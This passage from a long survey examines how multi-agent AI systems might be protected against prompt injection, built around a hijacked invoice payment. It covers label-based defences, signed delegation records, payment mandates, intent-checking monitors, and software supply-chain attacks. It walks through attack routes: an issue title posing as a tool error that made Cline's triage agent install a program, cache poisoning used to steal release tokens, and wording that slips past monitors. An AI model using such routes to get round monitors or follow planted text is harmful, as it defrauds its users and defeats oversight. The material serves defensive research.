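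SafeFlow's seven standard labels are more specific than "trusted" and "untrusted". Some mark sensitive sources, such as stored passwords, and others mark dangerous actions, such as sending data outside or deleting files. The system delays irreversible actions until it has examined the complete graph. It can then block a job in which one agent reads a password, another rewrites it and a third emails it, even though each step looks harmless alone.

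On four sets of harmful tasks, attacks on undefended agents succeeded 69.3% of the time on average, and SafeFlow reduced this to 12.7%. Agents still completed 89% to 92% of harmless tasks, compared with 94% to 97% without it. When Dai and colleagues let only three of the seven labels pass between agents, the attack success rate rose to 22.8%. Attacks designed to hide labels, split the work differently or disguise the tools succeeded 22.7% of the time.

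SafeFlow loses far fewer tasks than SPA or CaMeL but gives a weaker guarantee. A language model assigns the first labels and reconstructs the context of each step, so its errors carry through to the final decision. Dai and colleagues planted text in retrieved documents to mislead that model. A false claim of authorisation worked best, raising the attack success rate from 12.7% to 15.4%.

None of the standard labels covers moving money, so they would fit Alice's payment poorly. An extended set of 14 labels includes financial transfers. With that set, SafeFlow would release the payment if the task needed it and the payee was authorised. Someone would therefore still have to establish whether the account on the invoice counts as authorised.

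### A label from another organisation

All these tests took place inside a single system, where the same trusted software attached and checked every label. Suppose Alice's firm rents its invoice agent from a vendor. The account number then arrives with a label that the vendor's software attached and signed with the vendor's key. The signature confirms that the label came from the vendor, but not that the label is correct.

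A hijacked agent might mark the attacker's number as trusted if the vendor lets the model write its own labels. A careless vendor might mark everything its agent produces as trusted. The two firms may also define "trusted" differently, if one uses it for its own staff and the other for any logged-in customer. A list of sources would be clearer than a single word, but the vendor could still leave a source out.

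The receiver can protect itself by letting a sender's label lower its trust but never raise it:

label used = label claimed ⊔ receiver's own rating of the sender.

A hijacked agent then gains nothing by claiming that its data is trusted, and the receiver still heeds an honest warning. However, the receiver must again judge each agent as a whole. If the payments agent rates the vendor as untrusted, every invoice needs another check, but if it rates the vendor as trusted, it will accept a false label.

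Hardware attestation could narrow the gap by showing that the vendor runs an approved labelling program outside the model. It would not help if that program received wrong information about where a document came from. Signed records of how software was built have a similar problem.

### Signing what Alice asked for

Alice could also sign her original request with a key on her own device. FIDES and SPA do not need this, because the planner receives the user's words directly and the designers assume those words are genuine. The payments agent, however, is several hops away and never receives Alice's original words.

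A signature is no longer valid once the text is reworded. If Alice signs "Pay the supplier's latest invoice" and her assistant turns this into "Extract the payment details from the attached file", her signature doesn't match the new text. The assistant can sign its own version, but that proves only that the assistant wrote it. More usefully, it can forward Alice's signed sentence unchanged alongside its own instruction, and every later agent can do the same.

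This would help Sam, because an agent asked to make a wire transfer could read her signed request and see that it mentions only a summary and some drafts. A hijacked agent couldn't forge a different request without her key. The signed request would also need a date and a unique number, or the hijacked agent could attach a genuine request from last month to a fraudulent transfer.

Alice's signed sentence is genuine, but it fits the false payment as well as the real one. She could instead sign separate fields, such as a supplier, a maximum amount and a deadline, which software can compare exactly without a model to interpret them. These fields would work like the limits in a capability token and have the same weakness, because Alice doesn't know the account number when she signs.

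*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* discusses signatures on the material agents read, such as documentation from a known maintainer. It suggests a confirmed origin might justify a more permissive label, but warns that authentication "must not automatically confer trust".

### Who may raise a label

If untrusted data could never become trusted, Alice's firm could pay only accounts that someone had entered by hand. Information-flow systems therefore allow endorsement, which means deliberately treating particular untrusted data as trusted for a stated purpose. Endorsement serves the same purpose as the Accept pattern of Abadi and Fournet, in which trusted code checks a result and then regains its rights. The reliability of the "trusted" label then depends on how good the check was.

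The safest check is a fixed rule, such as matching the account number against the supplier register. But if the numbers match, the software could pay the one from the register, which was already trusted. Endorsement is needed when the register has no entry or a different one, as with a new supplier or a change of bank. A fixed rule then has no matching entry to confirm the number, and fraudsters would try to create the same situation.

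A person can settle such cases by calling the supplier on a number the firm already has, but people tire of frequent requests. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) extends FIDES so that an agent can ask the user to endorse a piece of data once instead of approving each action that follows from it. If an email contains a ten-item to-do list, the user answers one question instead of ten. The paper's agent, Prudentia, also plans around the actions that the policy restricts. On AgentDojo, it needed up to 1.9 times fewer human decisions than FIDES.

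They counted these decisions in runs without attacks and assumed that the person would approve every legitimate action, so the figure measures effort saved and not mistakes caught. Endorsing a whole email is also riskier than approving one action. If an attacker has hidden an extra item in the list, endorsing the email approves that item too, and the agent may carry it out without asking again. Kolluri and colleagues decided against a similar blanket permission for releasing private data, because whether a release is proper depends on the situation. The same argument seems to apply to invoices, since Alice might let her agents file an account number from one but not send money to that account.

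Hempel and colleagues keep each decision narrower. When the judge in Kairos releases an action, the data keeps its untrusted label, and the next action that uses it needs a new decision. This would limit an error to one payment, but the repeated delays hurt long tasks. In a test with open-ended tasks and simulated attacks, agents kept 90% of their usual success rate when they had to continue past one held action and 62% when there were two or more.

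Leaving endorsement to a model brings back the problem that labels were meant to solve. To decide whether to trust the invoice, the judge in Kairos has to read text that the attacker may have written, so the attacker can write text aimed at the judge as well as the agent. Hempel and colleagues acknowledge this and never let the judge release an action that an explicit rule forbids. They used no such rules in their tests, because a rule written with the attacks in mind would have inflated the results. Alice's firm could write a rule that blocks any payment to an account outside the register. The judge could then be wrong about the invoice without sending money to the attacker, but a person would have to add each new account to the register.

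## What software supply-chain security teaches about signed but malicious output

Companies that install software face a problem much like the payments agent's. They receive a file with a valid signature from a supplier they know, and must decide whether to run it. The software's supply chain is all the people, tools and machines that turn source code into that file. An attacker who controls any part of the chain may be able to get malicious code signed as if it were genuine.

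### An altered update at SolarWinds

SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that large organisations use to monitor their networks. In December 2020, the security company FireEye reported that attackers had hidden a backdoor in Orion's updates. FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020) describes one altered file that SolarWinds signed on 24 March that year. Customers' administrators downloaded the updates from SolarWinds' own website. After installation, the backdoor waited up to two weeks, then contacted the attackers' servers for commands.

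The attackers had put a tool on SolarWinds' build server, the machine that compiles source code into a finished program. CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT* explains how the tool worked:

1. Every second, it looked for a running copy of Microsoft's build program and checked whether it was building Orion.
2. If so, it checked the digest of one source file to make sure it was the expected version, since a failed build might have led developers to investigate.
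3. It saved a copy of that file and put a version containing the backdoor in its place before the compiler read it.
4. When the build finished, it restored the original.

A developer who read the source code before or after the build would have found nothing wrong. SolarWinds signed the finished program as usual. The signature proved that somebody with access to SolarWinds' signing key had signed this exact file. Customers also took it as evidence that the file matched SolarWinds' source code, which a signature can't show.

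Alice's invoice agent is in the same position as the build server, because the result goes wrong inside it before it signs.

### A trusted maintainer at xz

Many Linux systems include xz, a set of free data compression tools. In March 2024, a developer named Freund noticed that remote logins on a Debian test system were using too much processor time and traced the cause to a backdoor in xz. He first suspected that someone had compromised Debian's copy, but found the backdoor in the project's own releases (*backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund, 2024).

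In *xz backdoor*, xz's original author, Lasse Collin, writing as Larhzu, says that a fellow maintainer known as Jia Tan created and signed the release files for versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1. The signature correctly identified Jia Tan as their maker. Freund thought it unlikely that someone had hacked Jia Tan's computer, because the same person had discussed on several mailing lists "fixes" for the errors the backdoor caused.

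The signing key's rightful owner was apparently the attacker, so better protection for the key would not have helped. The equivalent in Alice's chain is a dishonest firm that runs the invoice agent as a service.

Part of the backdoor was easier to find than the one at SolarWinds. According to Freund's report, as quoted on Openwall (2024), one line was in the release files but not in the project's public source code, so anyone who compared the two could have found it. But release files for such projects normally contained some generated files that weren't in the public code, so a difference alone was not suspicious.

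A program can be malicious even if it matches clean source code perfectly. Ken Thompson's 1984 lecture "Reflections on Trusting Trust" describes an altered compiler that adds a secret password to the Unix login program whenever it compiles it, and adds both alterations to any new version of the compiler. The attacker can then remove the alterations from the compiler's source code, and each new compiler will still contain them. Source code is therefore good evidence of what a program does only if the tools that processed it are trustworthy. The problem is harder with an AI agent because a firm can read the agent's standing instructions, but the agent's behaviour also depends on model weights that nobody can read line by line.

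### Build provenance and public signing logs

One response is to sign a provenance record, which describes how the software was built. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a framework that defines these records and sets requirements for the platforms that produce them. A record typically names the build platform, source repository and build parameters, and includes a digest of the finished file.

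SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) explains the difference between its two higher build levels. At Level 2, a hosted platform runs the build and authenticates the record of how the package was built. This stops a stranger from publishing an impostor package with a record that names the real project's repository. At Level 3, the platform must also isolate builds from one another, keep its signing key out of their reach, and generate or check every field in the record so that code running in the build can't falsify it.

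Many projects sign these records through Sigstore, a free public service that spares them from looking after a long-lived signing key:

1. The platform that runs the build gives it a short-lived identity token naming the repository and the workflow, which is the script that defines the build.
2. Sigstore's certificate authority checks the token and issues a short-lived certificate for a new temporary key.
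3. The build signs its record with that key.
4. Sigstore adds the signature to a public log that anyone can read and nobody can quietly rewrite.

Software that installs the package can check the certificate, the signature and the log entry. A project can also watch the log for releases it didn't make. The installing software still needs a rule about whose signature to accept. *Verified Builds*, a practitioner's guide, warns that a policy will accept a file signed by anyone if it checks only whether the signature is valid.

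Some supply-chain security practices transfer well to agents. The software that runs an agent could record the model, the standing instructions and a digest of each document it read, without letting the model write any of the fields. SLSA's newer Source Track, which records who reviewed a change to the source code, would suit parts of an agent that change slowly, such as its standing instructions and tool descriptions.

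A log would help Alice less than it helps a software project. A project's maintainers can spot a release they never planned, but Alice expects one payment to her supplier, so seeing one in the log wouldn't alert her. The log would probably also have to be private, since few firms would publish a list of their payments.

### An issue title that led to a release of Cline

In February 2026, someone published an unauthorised version of Cline, an open-source coding assistant. For a period before that, a planted line of text could have given an attacker access to Cline's release process. Security researcher Adnan Khan had found and reported the weakness (adnanthekhan, 2026, *Clinejection*).

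On 21 December 2025, Cline had started using an AI agent to sort issues, such as bug reports, filed on GitHub, where its code is hosted. Anyone with a GitHub account could start the agent by opening an issue. The agent could run commands, and Cline's software pasted the issue's title directly into the agent's instructions. Khan tested a title that imitated a tool error, similar to those Triedman and colleagues used, and included an instruction to install a helper program before continuing. In a copy of Cline's repository, the agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5, installed the program every time.

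Cline had limited what the agent could do. According to Cline's *Postmortem* (2026), it could read the code and write to issues, but it had none of the credentials for publishing releases. However, it shared a cache, a store of files saved to speed up later work, with the process that published a test release every night. An attacker could use this connection as follows:

1. Open an issue whose title gets the agent to run the attacker's program.
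2. Fill the cache with more than 10 gigabytes of junk, so that GitHub deletes the genuine files.
3. Save malicious files under the names that the nightly process expects.
4. Wait for the nightly process to load them, then steal its publishing tokens.

These tokens could publish ordinary releases as well as test ones. Khan reported the problem on 1 January and tried several times to reach the company, but got no reply until he published his findings on 9 February. Cline then removed the vulnerable workflows within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials, but it deleted the wrong token for npm, the main public registry of JavaScript packages. When Cline checked npm's management page, it saw no active tokens because the page didn't list the exposed one. The next day, Khan passed on an anonymous message from someone who claimed to have working credentials, and Cline replied that it had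 revoked them all.

On 17 February, someone used the surviving token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. GitHub Advisory Database's *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026) says the only change was an instruction to install OpenClaw, a separate open-source AI agent. Cline replaced the release after about eight hours. The release was downloaded about 4,000 times, according to Likhith's *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (2026). Cline called the addition benign. Likhith, whose company sells tools for detecting such releases, was more concerned, because OpenClaw runs continuously with wide access to a computer's files and commands.

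The token was probably stolen through the AI agent, but these accounts don't prove it. Khan found signs that someone had tampered with the cache between 31 January and 3 February. He considered the issue-sorting agent the most obvious way in, but could not confirm that the intruder had used it.

The separation of permissions failed even though the agent never sent a request to the release process. Even a perfect record of delegation would not have revealed the failure, because there was no delegation. Firms that want to contain a hijacked agent therefore have to consider the caches, notes and folders it shares with other programs, as well as the agents it can contact.

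Provenance could have helped with this release. Likhith's monitoring system flagged it within 14 minutes, partly because it came from a user account and had no provenance record, whereas earlier releases had come from Cline's automated process with one. However, the official advisory says that publishing "now uses" provenance, which suggests that Cline adopted it only after the attack. If Likhith is right, a customer who required provenance would have rejected version 2.3.0 and accepted the releases before it. Endor Labs' *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* supports Likhith's account. It describes a long-lived token that apparently bypassed an established publishing process.

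### Malicious packages with valid provenance

Three months later, attackers used a similar route to publish malicious packages that did have valid provenance. On 11 May 2026, they released 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a popular collection of JavaScript libraries, within six minutes. Unit 42 says the campaign produced the first malicious npm packages with valid SLSA provenance.

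The attackers proposed a change to TanStack's code. A misconfigured workflow ran the proposed code with the project's privileges, and the code planted files in a shared cache. When the genuine release workflow loaded those files, the malicious code read that workflow's identity token from the machine's memory. The attackers used the token to publish the packages and get records signed through Sigstore. The records correctly named the build platform, the repository and the release workflow.

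Several reports said that the TanStack packages had SLSA Level 3 provenance. SLSA's maintainers dispute this, because npm's built-in provenance records reach only Level 2, and a Level 3 platform would have prevented one build from poisoning another's cache. They have an interest in defending the framework, but their argument is sound for this attack, since the isolation rules specifically forbid this method. The maintainers also concede that an attacker who fully controls the code inside a trusted build can still produce a record that passes every check. Requiring the expected platform and workflow would not have stopped the TanStack packages either, because they came from the genuine platform and workflow.

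Both workflow runs that published the packages ended in failure, which could have exposed the attack. SLSA therefore suggests an alert whenever a failed run publishes something. Such an alert would not catch Alice's payment, because every step in her chain finishes normally.

The isolation rules for provenance can also protect her, but only partly. Level 3 requires that nothing outside a build can influence it except through declared parameters. An agent platform built to the same standard could prevent one customer's task from leaving instructions in another's notes. But the invoice is a declared input, so the planted line would still reach the invoice agent.

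### Stating the steps in advance

Provenance records what happened, but someone still has to decide whether that was acceptable. With in-toto, an open framework for securing the whole supply chain, the project owner makes much of this decision beforehand by signing a layout that lists the required steps, the keys of the people or programs allowed to perform each one, and how the steps should connect. Whoever performs a step signs a record containing digests of its input and output files. Before installing the software, a customer's program checks that every required step took place, that the right party signed each record, and that the files leaving one step match those entering the next.

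This would expose someone who skipped a review or swapped a file between steps. It would probably have missed the SolarWinds attack, which took place within a single step. The attackers' tool replaced the source file after the build had started and restored it afterwards, so digests taken before and after the build would both have matched the clean version.

Alice's firm always handles invoices in the same way, so it could write a layout for them. If the layout only required the invoice agent to read the document and the payments agent to pay, the false payment would pass, because each agent did its assigned job in the right order. The firm could also require a lookup in the supplier register and require the payment to use its result. The invoice agent then couldn't skip the lookup or replace the account number it returned.

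Like a "may_act" list, a fixed layout is less suitable when agents choose their partners during a task. If the firm let agents amend the layout, a hijacked agent could amend it too. The layout could instead permit, say, any translator from an approved list, which works for predictable needs. Liu and Yu (2026), in *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, give the fixed layout as the main difference between in-toto and their own design, which records delegations that agents create on demand.

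### Rebuilding software to compare the results

A reproducible build produces the same file, bit for bit, whenever someone compiles the same source code with the same tools and settings. Developers have to remove anything that varies between builds, such as the time of compilation or the order in which the computer lists files. Independent parties can then rebuild the software on their own machines and compare digests. An attacker has to compromise every machine in the same way to avoid detection.

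The method directly addresses what happened at SolarWinds. Building the same source code on a clean machine would have produced a program without the backdoor, and its digest would have differed from the signed one. The table gives the likely result for all four cases.

| Release | What the valid signature or credential proved | What a clean rebuild from the project's source code would show |
|---|---|---|
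| SolarWinds Orion | Somebody with access to SolarWinds' key signed the file | A program without the backdoor |
| xz 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 | Jia Tan made the release | A missing line, among many ordinary differences |
| Cline 2.3.0 | The publisher had a working token for the package | A package without the added instruction |
| TanStack packages | The signer had the release workflow's identity | Packages without the malicious code |

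A rebuild can't detect a compromise that all the rebuilders share. If they had all started from Jia Tan's release files, they would all have reproduced the backdoor. If they had all used Thompson's altered compiler, their results would have matched and every copy would have contained the secret password.

Exact rebuilding usually fails for agents because a language model's output varies between runs. Most systems choose words partly at random, and even when a model is set to pick the most likely word each time, small rounding differences in the hardware can change the output. Two summaries with the same meaning but different wording have unrelated digests. An auditor can still save the model's outputs and feed them to a second copy of the ordinary software around the model. This would show whether that software had been tampered with, but not whether the model had been hijacked.

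A more practical test is to have a second agent read the same invoice and compare the two readings only on the fields that matter, such as the amount and the account number. If the readings differ, at least one is wrong. One agent might have misread a digit, or the planted line might have hijacked only one of them, which is more likely if they use different models. Most disagreements, however, would come from ordinary errors. Suppose a firm processes 10,000 invoices and each agent independently misreads 1% of them. Those errors would cause about 200 disagreements. If ten invoices contained planted instructions, and half of those hijacked exactly one agent, the attacks would add only five more.

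If the agents agree, the firm learns less than it does from matching builds. Rebuilders compile the same source code on different machines because any one machine might be compromised. In Alice's case, the invoice may be forged, and two honest agents would both copy the forged account number from it. The second agent would need to get the account number from somewhere else, such as the supplier register or last year's payments.

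### Signing an agent's output and its ancestry

Liu and Yu apply signed records directly to chains of agents so that, after an incident, an investigator can determine who released a particular output and whether each organisation in the chain had approved the handover that led to it. They call the service that hosts an agent and controls its signing key the "deployer".

When an agent produces an output that needs a record, the deployer's software computes a digest of the output. The software then signs the digest along with the deployer's name, the agent's identifiers, the creation and expiry times, a number used only once, and a reference to the record of the agent that delegated the work. The model never has access to the key and doesn't fill in any of the fields. Each record also includes the number of hops before it, so nobody can shorten the chain unnoticed.

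Handovers between organisations need two further signatures. If a parent deployer A delegates to a child deployer B, both sign

τ = (purpose tag, H(A's record), B's record),

where H is a digest function and the purpose tag stops anyone from reusing the signature in another protocol. B's record already contains the digest of B's output, so A has to sign after B's agent has produced its answer.

The second signature matters if someone steals B's key. In a simpler design, where each record contains a digest of the previous one and only the child signs, the thief could attach B's work to any parent record they could see. With two signatures, the thief also needs A's approval. The second signature would defeat the splice Chhaya described if agent X had only copied agent N's token, because N's deployer would also have to sign. It would not help if the attacker controlled the signing keys on both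 sides.

Liu and Yu altered valid chains in 27,000 ways, for instance by removing an agent from the middle or moving one to another chain, and their software rejected every one. They rightly describe this as a test of the software rather than an estimate of its security, since they chose the kinds of alteration themselves. They also ran 30 tasks in which one agent found another through A2A, the second used a tool, and a local language model wrote the answer, and every record passed verification. When they simulated a thief who had only the child's key, the two-signature design rejected the false claim, but the simpler design accepted it.

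The average task took 813 milliseconds with two signatures and 771 without any records. The simpler design averaged 826, although it does less work, so 30 tasks are too few to measure the small added time precisely. In a separate test on three Amazon servers, creating a record took 3.7 milliseconds and checking it took 5.0, excluding the usual encryption of the connection. The larger practical drawback is that the parent deployer has to be online to sign each handover, and the delegation fails if it doesn't respond.

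The design assumes that each deployer's software is honest and that somebody controls which deployers may join. It doesn't yet cover outputs sent in pieces, or stop someone from presenting the same record to two different recipients. Liu and Yu state that the design does not prevent prompt injection, and that a trusted system will sign an output that an attacker has dictated.

The false payment from Alice's firm would therefore pass every check. But after the loss, an investigator with the saved messages could show which deployer first released the false number, and a vendor that ran the invoice agent could not plausibly deny releasing it. The records have no field for the documents an agent read, so the vendor could still dispute whether the number came from the invoice or from its own agent's mistake. To settle that dispute, the firm would need to keep the original document, or at least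 a digest of it.

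## Checking an action against what the person asked for

Signed records can help Alice's firm trace a false payment after the money has gone. To stop the payment, somebody would have to compare it with what Alice asked for before it goes through. Existing systems compare a proposed action with an exact action that somebody approved, a structured description of the task, or the meaning of a request in ordinary language. Software can compare exact actions without error, but this helps only if the approved action was the right one. Comparing meanings requires less from Alice but produces more mistakes.

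### A token for one exact action

Coetzee (2026), in *Transaction-Bound Authorization Tokens for Software and AI Agents (SPT-Txn)*, proposes a token that permits a single action and expires within seconds. The proposal is an individual Internet-Draft, separate from the IETF's own transaction tokens. An agent first declares what it is about to do. For a payment, the declaration might be:

```
{
  "tool": "pay",
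  "params": {"account": "40118827", "amount": "1200.00"},
  "target": "bank"
}
```

The issuer puts a digest of this declaration in the token:

d = SHA-256(fixed label ‖ 0x00 ‖ standard form of the declaration),

where ‖ joins pieces of data together. When the call arrives, a checking program in front of the bank's service computes the digest again from the actual call. It refuses the call if the two digests differ or if the token has no digest.

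The standard form matters because programs can write or read the same data in different ways. Suppose a declaration contained two "account" fields, and the issuer's software read the first while the bank's read the last. The digest could then match even though the bank paid an account the issuer never considered. Coetzee ranks such a mismatch as the most likely serious risk. The draft therefore rejects duplicate fields and requires amounts of money to be text and the issuer and checker to use the same code.

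Coetzee describes the digest as a direct defence against goal hijacking, because a manipulated agent can use its token only for the action it declared. That is right if the hijack happens after the declaration, but in Alice's chain it happens before. The payments agent would declare a payment to the attacker's account, the issuer would sign the digest, and the call would match it exactly. The draft acknowledges that it doesn't judge whether a declared action is wise, and that it offers no defence against an agent that does something harmful it has permission to do.

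Each token also includes a coded reference to the person who authorised the first token in the chain. This connects the payment to Alice, but she may never have seen it. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes SUDP, a design that involves the user directly by tying their own approval to a standardised description of the operation.

### Signed payment mandates

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google introduced in 2025, applies the same idea to shopping. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two signed documents, called mandates. A Checkout Mandate covers what the user is buying, and a Payment Mandate covers how the user pays for it. When the user is present, a purchase works like this:

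1. The merchant signs the final basket and sends it to the user's shopping agent.
2. The agent fills in the two mandates, which contain a digest of the signed basket.
3. A "Trusted Surface", a screen that runs on ordinary software with no language model, shows the mandates to the user and collects a signature.
4. The merchant and the companies that handle the payment check the mandates before the money moves.

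A Payment Mandate must name the payee, the amount and the payment method. If a hijacked agent changes the payee after the user signs, the signature no longer matches.

The user can also approve limits in advance and not be present for the purchase. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of buying a pair of shoes when the price drops below $100. The user signs an "open" mandate with constraints such as a list of allowed payees, a range of amounts or a total budget. The agent later signs a "closed" mandate for a particular purchase, and the companies that receive it check it against the constraints. If Alice signed a list containing only her supplier before anyone opened the invoice, the line planted in the invoice could not add a payee.

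However, AP2 doesn't fully fit Alice's case. A mandate lists the payee's identifier, name and optionally website, but not their bank account. This is reasonable for card payments, which the first version was built around, because the shopper never supplies the merchant's account number. For bank transfers, which are planned for a later version, something must also tie the payee's identifier to the right account. Otherwise a hijacked agent could combine the supplier's name with the attacker's account. AP2 also doesn't address one shopping agent passing a mandate to another, so it doesn't yet cover a chain like Alice's.

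A limit on total spending can fail when agents work in parallel. If two agents each request 3,000 from a budget of 5,000 at the same moment, both requests may pass before the system records either one. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes an extension to AP2 that prevents failures from overlapping requests by letting each authorisation be used only once. The paper's own protocol sets aside part of the budget before it issues a credential for the payment.

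### Approval on a separate device

Alice may be away from her desk when an agent needs her approval. *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow* (Fernandez, Walter and colleagues, 2021) specifies a method, known as CIBA, that lets a user approve a request on a different device from the one where it started. As Otsuka and colleagues explain, an agent using CIBA contacts the identity provider, the service that checks the user's login, and the provider sends a prompt to the user's phone. If the user approves, the provider issues a token to the agent.

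The phone gives good evidence that Alice approved something, but the requesting side may have written the text she read. Under a February profile of CIBA from ConnectID (2026), an Australian identity scheme, a request to share identity details must include a readable statement of its purpose. If payments worked the same way, a hijacked agent could write "Pay Acme's March invoice, 1,200". The statement would be true, but Alice would approve the payment without seeing the account number.

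Ordinary software could write the prompt instead, using the same fields that the digest covers. AP2's Trusted Surface similarly displays the mandate that the user signs. The agent then can't describe one payment and make another. But Alice probably doesn't know her supplier's account number by heart, so seeing the attacker's might not alarm her. A more useful prompt would add a fact from outside the invoice, such as "You have never paid this account before." That would give her a reason to phone the supplier.

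The table compares the methods, assuming that each payee's identifier belongs to only one bank account.

| Check | If an agent changes the account after approval | If the invoice already contains the attacker's account |
|---|---|---|
| SPT-Txn digest | Stops the payment | Allows the payment |
| AP2, with Alice signing the final payment | Stops the payment | Allows it unless Alice notices |
| AP2, with Alice listing payees before anyone opens the invoice | Stops it unless the new payee is also on the list | Stops the payment |
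| CIBA with a message the agent writes | Allows it unless the token also fixes the account | Allows it, and Alice may not see the account |

Methods that depend on Alice's attention get weaker as the number of requests grows. Otsuka and colleagues argue that CIBA can't keep up with the number of actions autonomous agents take, though they give no measurements. A person who spent 20 seconds on each of 300 requests a day would spend 100 minutes a day approving them. If one request in 3,000 were false, that person would see a false one about every ten days.

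Login prompts provide some evidence that people under pressure approve requests they should refuse. In 2022, Uber reported that an attacker with a contractor's password had repeatedly triggered approval requests until the contractor accepted one. There is less evidence about agents, since neither *Bounded Agents* nor Kolluri and colleagues tested how often a real person would catch a false payment. Asking Alice only about payments to new accounts would probably help more than asking her about every payment. If 2% of her payments went to new accounts, she would get six requests a day instead of 300.

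### Agentic JWT and registered workflows

A firm can also approve a kind of task in advance instead of approving each action. *Agentic JWT* (Goswami, 2025) ties every call an agent makes to a step in a workflow that developers have registered with the token issuer. Goswami compares an ordinary OAuth permission to being allowed into a building, and an intent to being allowed to do one particular job inside.

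Each agent's program includes a small library that handles its tokens. When the agent wants to call a service, the library computes

checksum = H(prompt template, tools, configuration),

where H is a digest function. It sends the checksum to the issuer along with the current workflow step and the list of agents that delegated the work. The issuer checks that the agent is registered, the checksum matches, the workflow allows this step and the delegation is valid. It then issues a token naming the workflow, the step and the agents involved. Using the token requires proof of possession.

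This would protect Sam, because a workflow for summarising mail would have no step for sending money, but it would not protect Alice, whose agents follow the registered steps in the registered order. The token can include details of the job, such as the code repository and branch in Goswami's example. It could also include an account number, but that number would come from the invoice.

"Intent" in this design therefore means what a developer expected users to want. That may be close enough for a service that does the same few jobs every day. The design is less suitable for a general assistant, because the firm has to register every new workflow and re-register an agent whenever its prompt or tools change. Goswami allows firms to switch off workflow tracking, but this removes some of the protection.

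The checksum covers a template but not the text that software inserts into it while the agent is working. Some of that text comes from outside and can carry a prompt injection, which Goswami concedes is hard to distinguish from legitimate text. The design accepts only approved kinds of substitution, but Goswami has not yet tested this restriction across a range of real situations. The library also reports its own checksum, so a tampered copy might report the genuine value. Goswami offers attestation from a trusted execution environment as an option.

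Goswami built a test system in which four agents find and patch vulnerable software. Goswami reports that the design blocked all the threat requests but leaves the full results to a later publication. The proposal is now an individual Internet-Draft, *Secure Intent Protocol* (Goswami, 2026), whose current version expires on 29 December 2026.

### SentinelAgent and the meaning of a request

A system that compares meanings could check tasks that no developer had foreseen. *SentinelAgent* (Patil, 2026) describes one designed for chains of agents in US federal agencies. When a person makes a request, a central service stores it in a signed token, both as text and as a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Before delegating a subtask, an agent must describe it to this service, which compares the description with the person's original request rather than the previous agent's version,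 so that small changes don't add up over many delegations.

The comparison uses the text, not the vector, and has three stages:

1. A filter looks for suspicious words, such as "exfiltrate".
2. A small language model decides whether the subtask contradicts the original request, follows from it or is neutral. The service rejects only contradictions.
3. If the model finds a contradiction, the service overrules it when the description contains a harmless-sounding word such as "verify" or "calculate" and no suspicious ones.

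The third stage exists because the model tends to classify a change of topic as a contradiction. For example, an agent paying a foreign invoice might legitimately need to look up an exchange rate, even though the two tasks don't sound much alike.

Patil separates this check, which can only estimate whether a subtask preserves the person's intent, from six properties that follow fixed rules.

| Property | What the service checks | Kind of check |
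|---|---|---|
| Authority only narrows | The next agent's permissions are a subset of the current agent's | Fixed rule |
| Policies stay in force | Every policy on the original request still applies | Fixed rule |
| Actions are traceable | Digests link each token to the one before it | Fixed rule |
| Damage is contained | High-risk actions need fresh permission, so revocation stops them at once | Fixed rule |
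| Only permitted calls | Each call to a service is on the token's list | Fixed rule |
| Only permitted outputs | The type of each result is on the token's list | Fixed rule |
| Intent is preserved | The subtask doesn't appear to contradict the original request | Estimate |

Patil also used a model checker, a program that explores every state a simplified version of a system can reach. It found no violation of the six fixed rules in about 2.7 million states. The result is good evidence for the design, although a bug in the real service could still break a rule.

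### Detection and false alarms

Patil tested SentinelAgent on 516 scenarios, of which 150 were attacks and 366 were legitimate work.

| Checks in use | Attacks caught, out of 150 | False alarms, out of 366 |
|---|---|---|
| Intent, with an off-the-shelf model | 20 | 0 |
| Permitted calls | 130 | 0 |
| Permitted outputs | 20 | 0 |
| Permitted calls and outputs | 150 | 0 |
| Intent, permitted calls and outputs | 150 | 0 |

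The two fixed rules caught every attack without the intent check, so Patil values that check for stopping some attacks before the agent gets a token, not for catching more of them. The perfect score is also weak evidence about other attacks, because Patil wrote both the defence and the test, and designed each type of attack so that at least one of these checks could catch it. Separate tests with different methods of attack also had no failures, but Patil acknowledges that an outside benchmark would be stronger evidence.

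Training improved the intent check. The off-the-shelf model detected 1.7% of the malicious requests in a set of government delegation requests. After training on 190 examples, it detected 88.3% of the malicious requests that Patil had held back from each round of training. The paper also lists 88.3% as the trained model's result on the 150 attacks, but no whole number of attacks gives that percentage, since 132 would be 88.0% and 133 would be 88.7%. The figure probably comes from the smaller set of government requests.

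The trained model also raised false alarms on 12.3% of legitimate requests, before the third stage overruled any of those alarms. At that rate, if the errors were independent, a legitimate job with six delegations would have about a 54% chance of at least one false alarm. Attacks are also rare. If 10 of 10,000 requests were malicious, the model would catch about nine and wrongly flag about 1,230 legitimate ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be correct.

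The third stage removed all the false alarms in Patil's test, but an attacker has an obvious way past it, because a hijacked agent writes its own description of the subtask and can include a word like "verify". When Patil paraphrased 23 attacks to sound harmless, the intent check as a whole caught only three. The fixed rules caught the others, because those attacks still needed a call or an output that wasn't on the list.

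Alice's false payment needs neither. "Pay 1,200 to account 40118827 for Acme's invoice" fits her request no matter who owns the account. Patil states that an attack would succeed if it used a permitted call, produced a permitted type of output and came with a harmless description.

### Requests with two meanings

Sometimes the text of a request doesn't show whether the work is proper. Patil wrote eight such requests. For example, "Compile veteran outreach data for partner organizations" might mean arranging support for veterans or selling their details to insurers. The off-the-shelf model rated all eight as neutral, the trained model rated six as neutral, and the filter for suspicious words flagged none.

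Patil concludes that no deterministic method can classify every such request correctly unless people write in a restricted formal language. He argues by analogy with Rice's theorem, a result in computer science that no general method can decide non-trivial questions about what programs do, but doesn't claim a formal proof. The eight examples also show that if the same words describe both the good and the bad version, a method that estimates probabilities can't separate them from the words alone either. It would need other information, such as who the partner organisations are.

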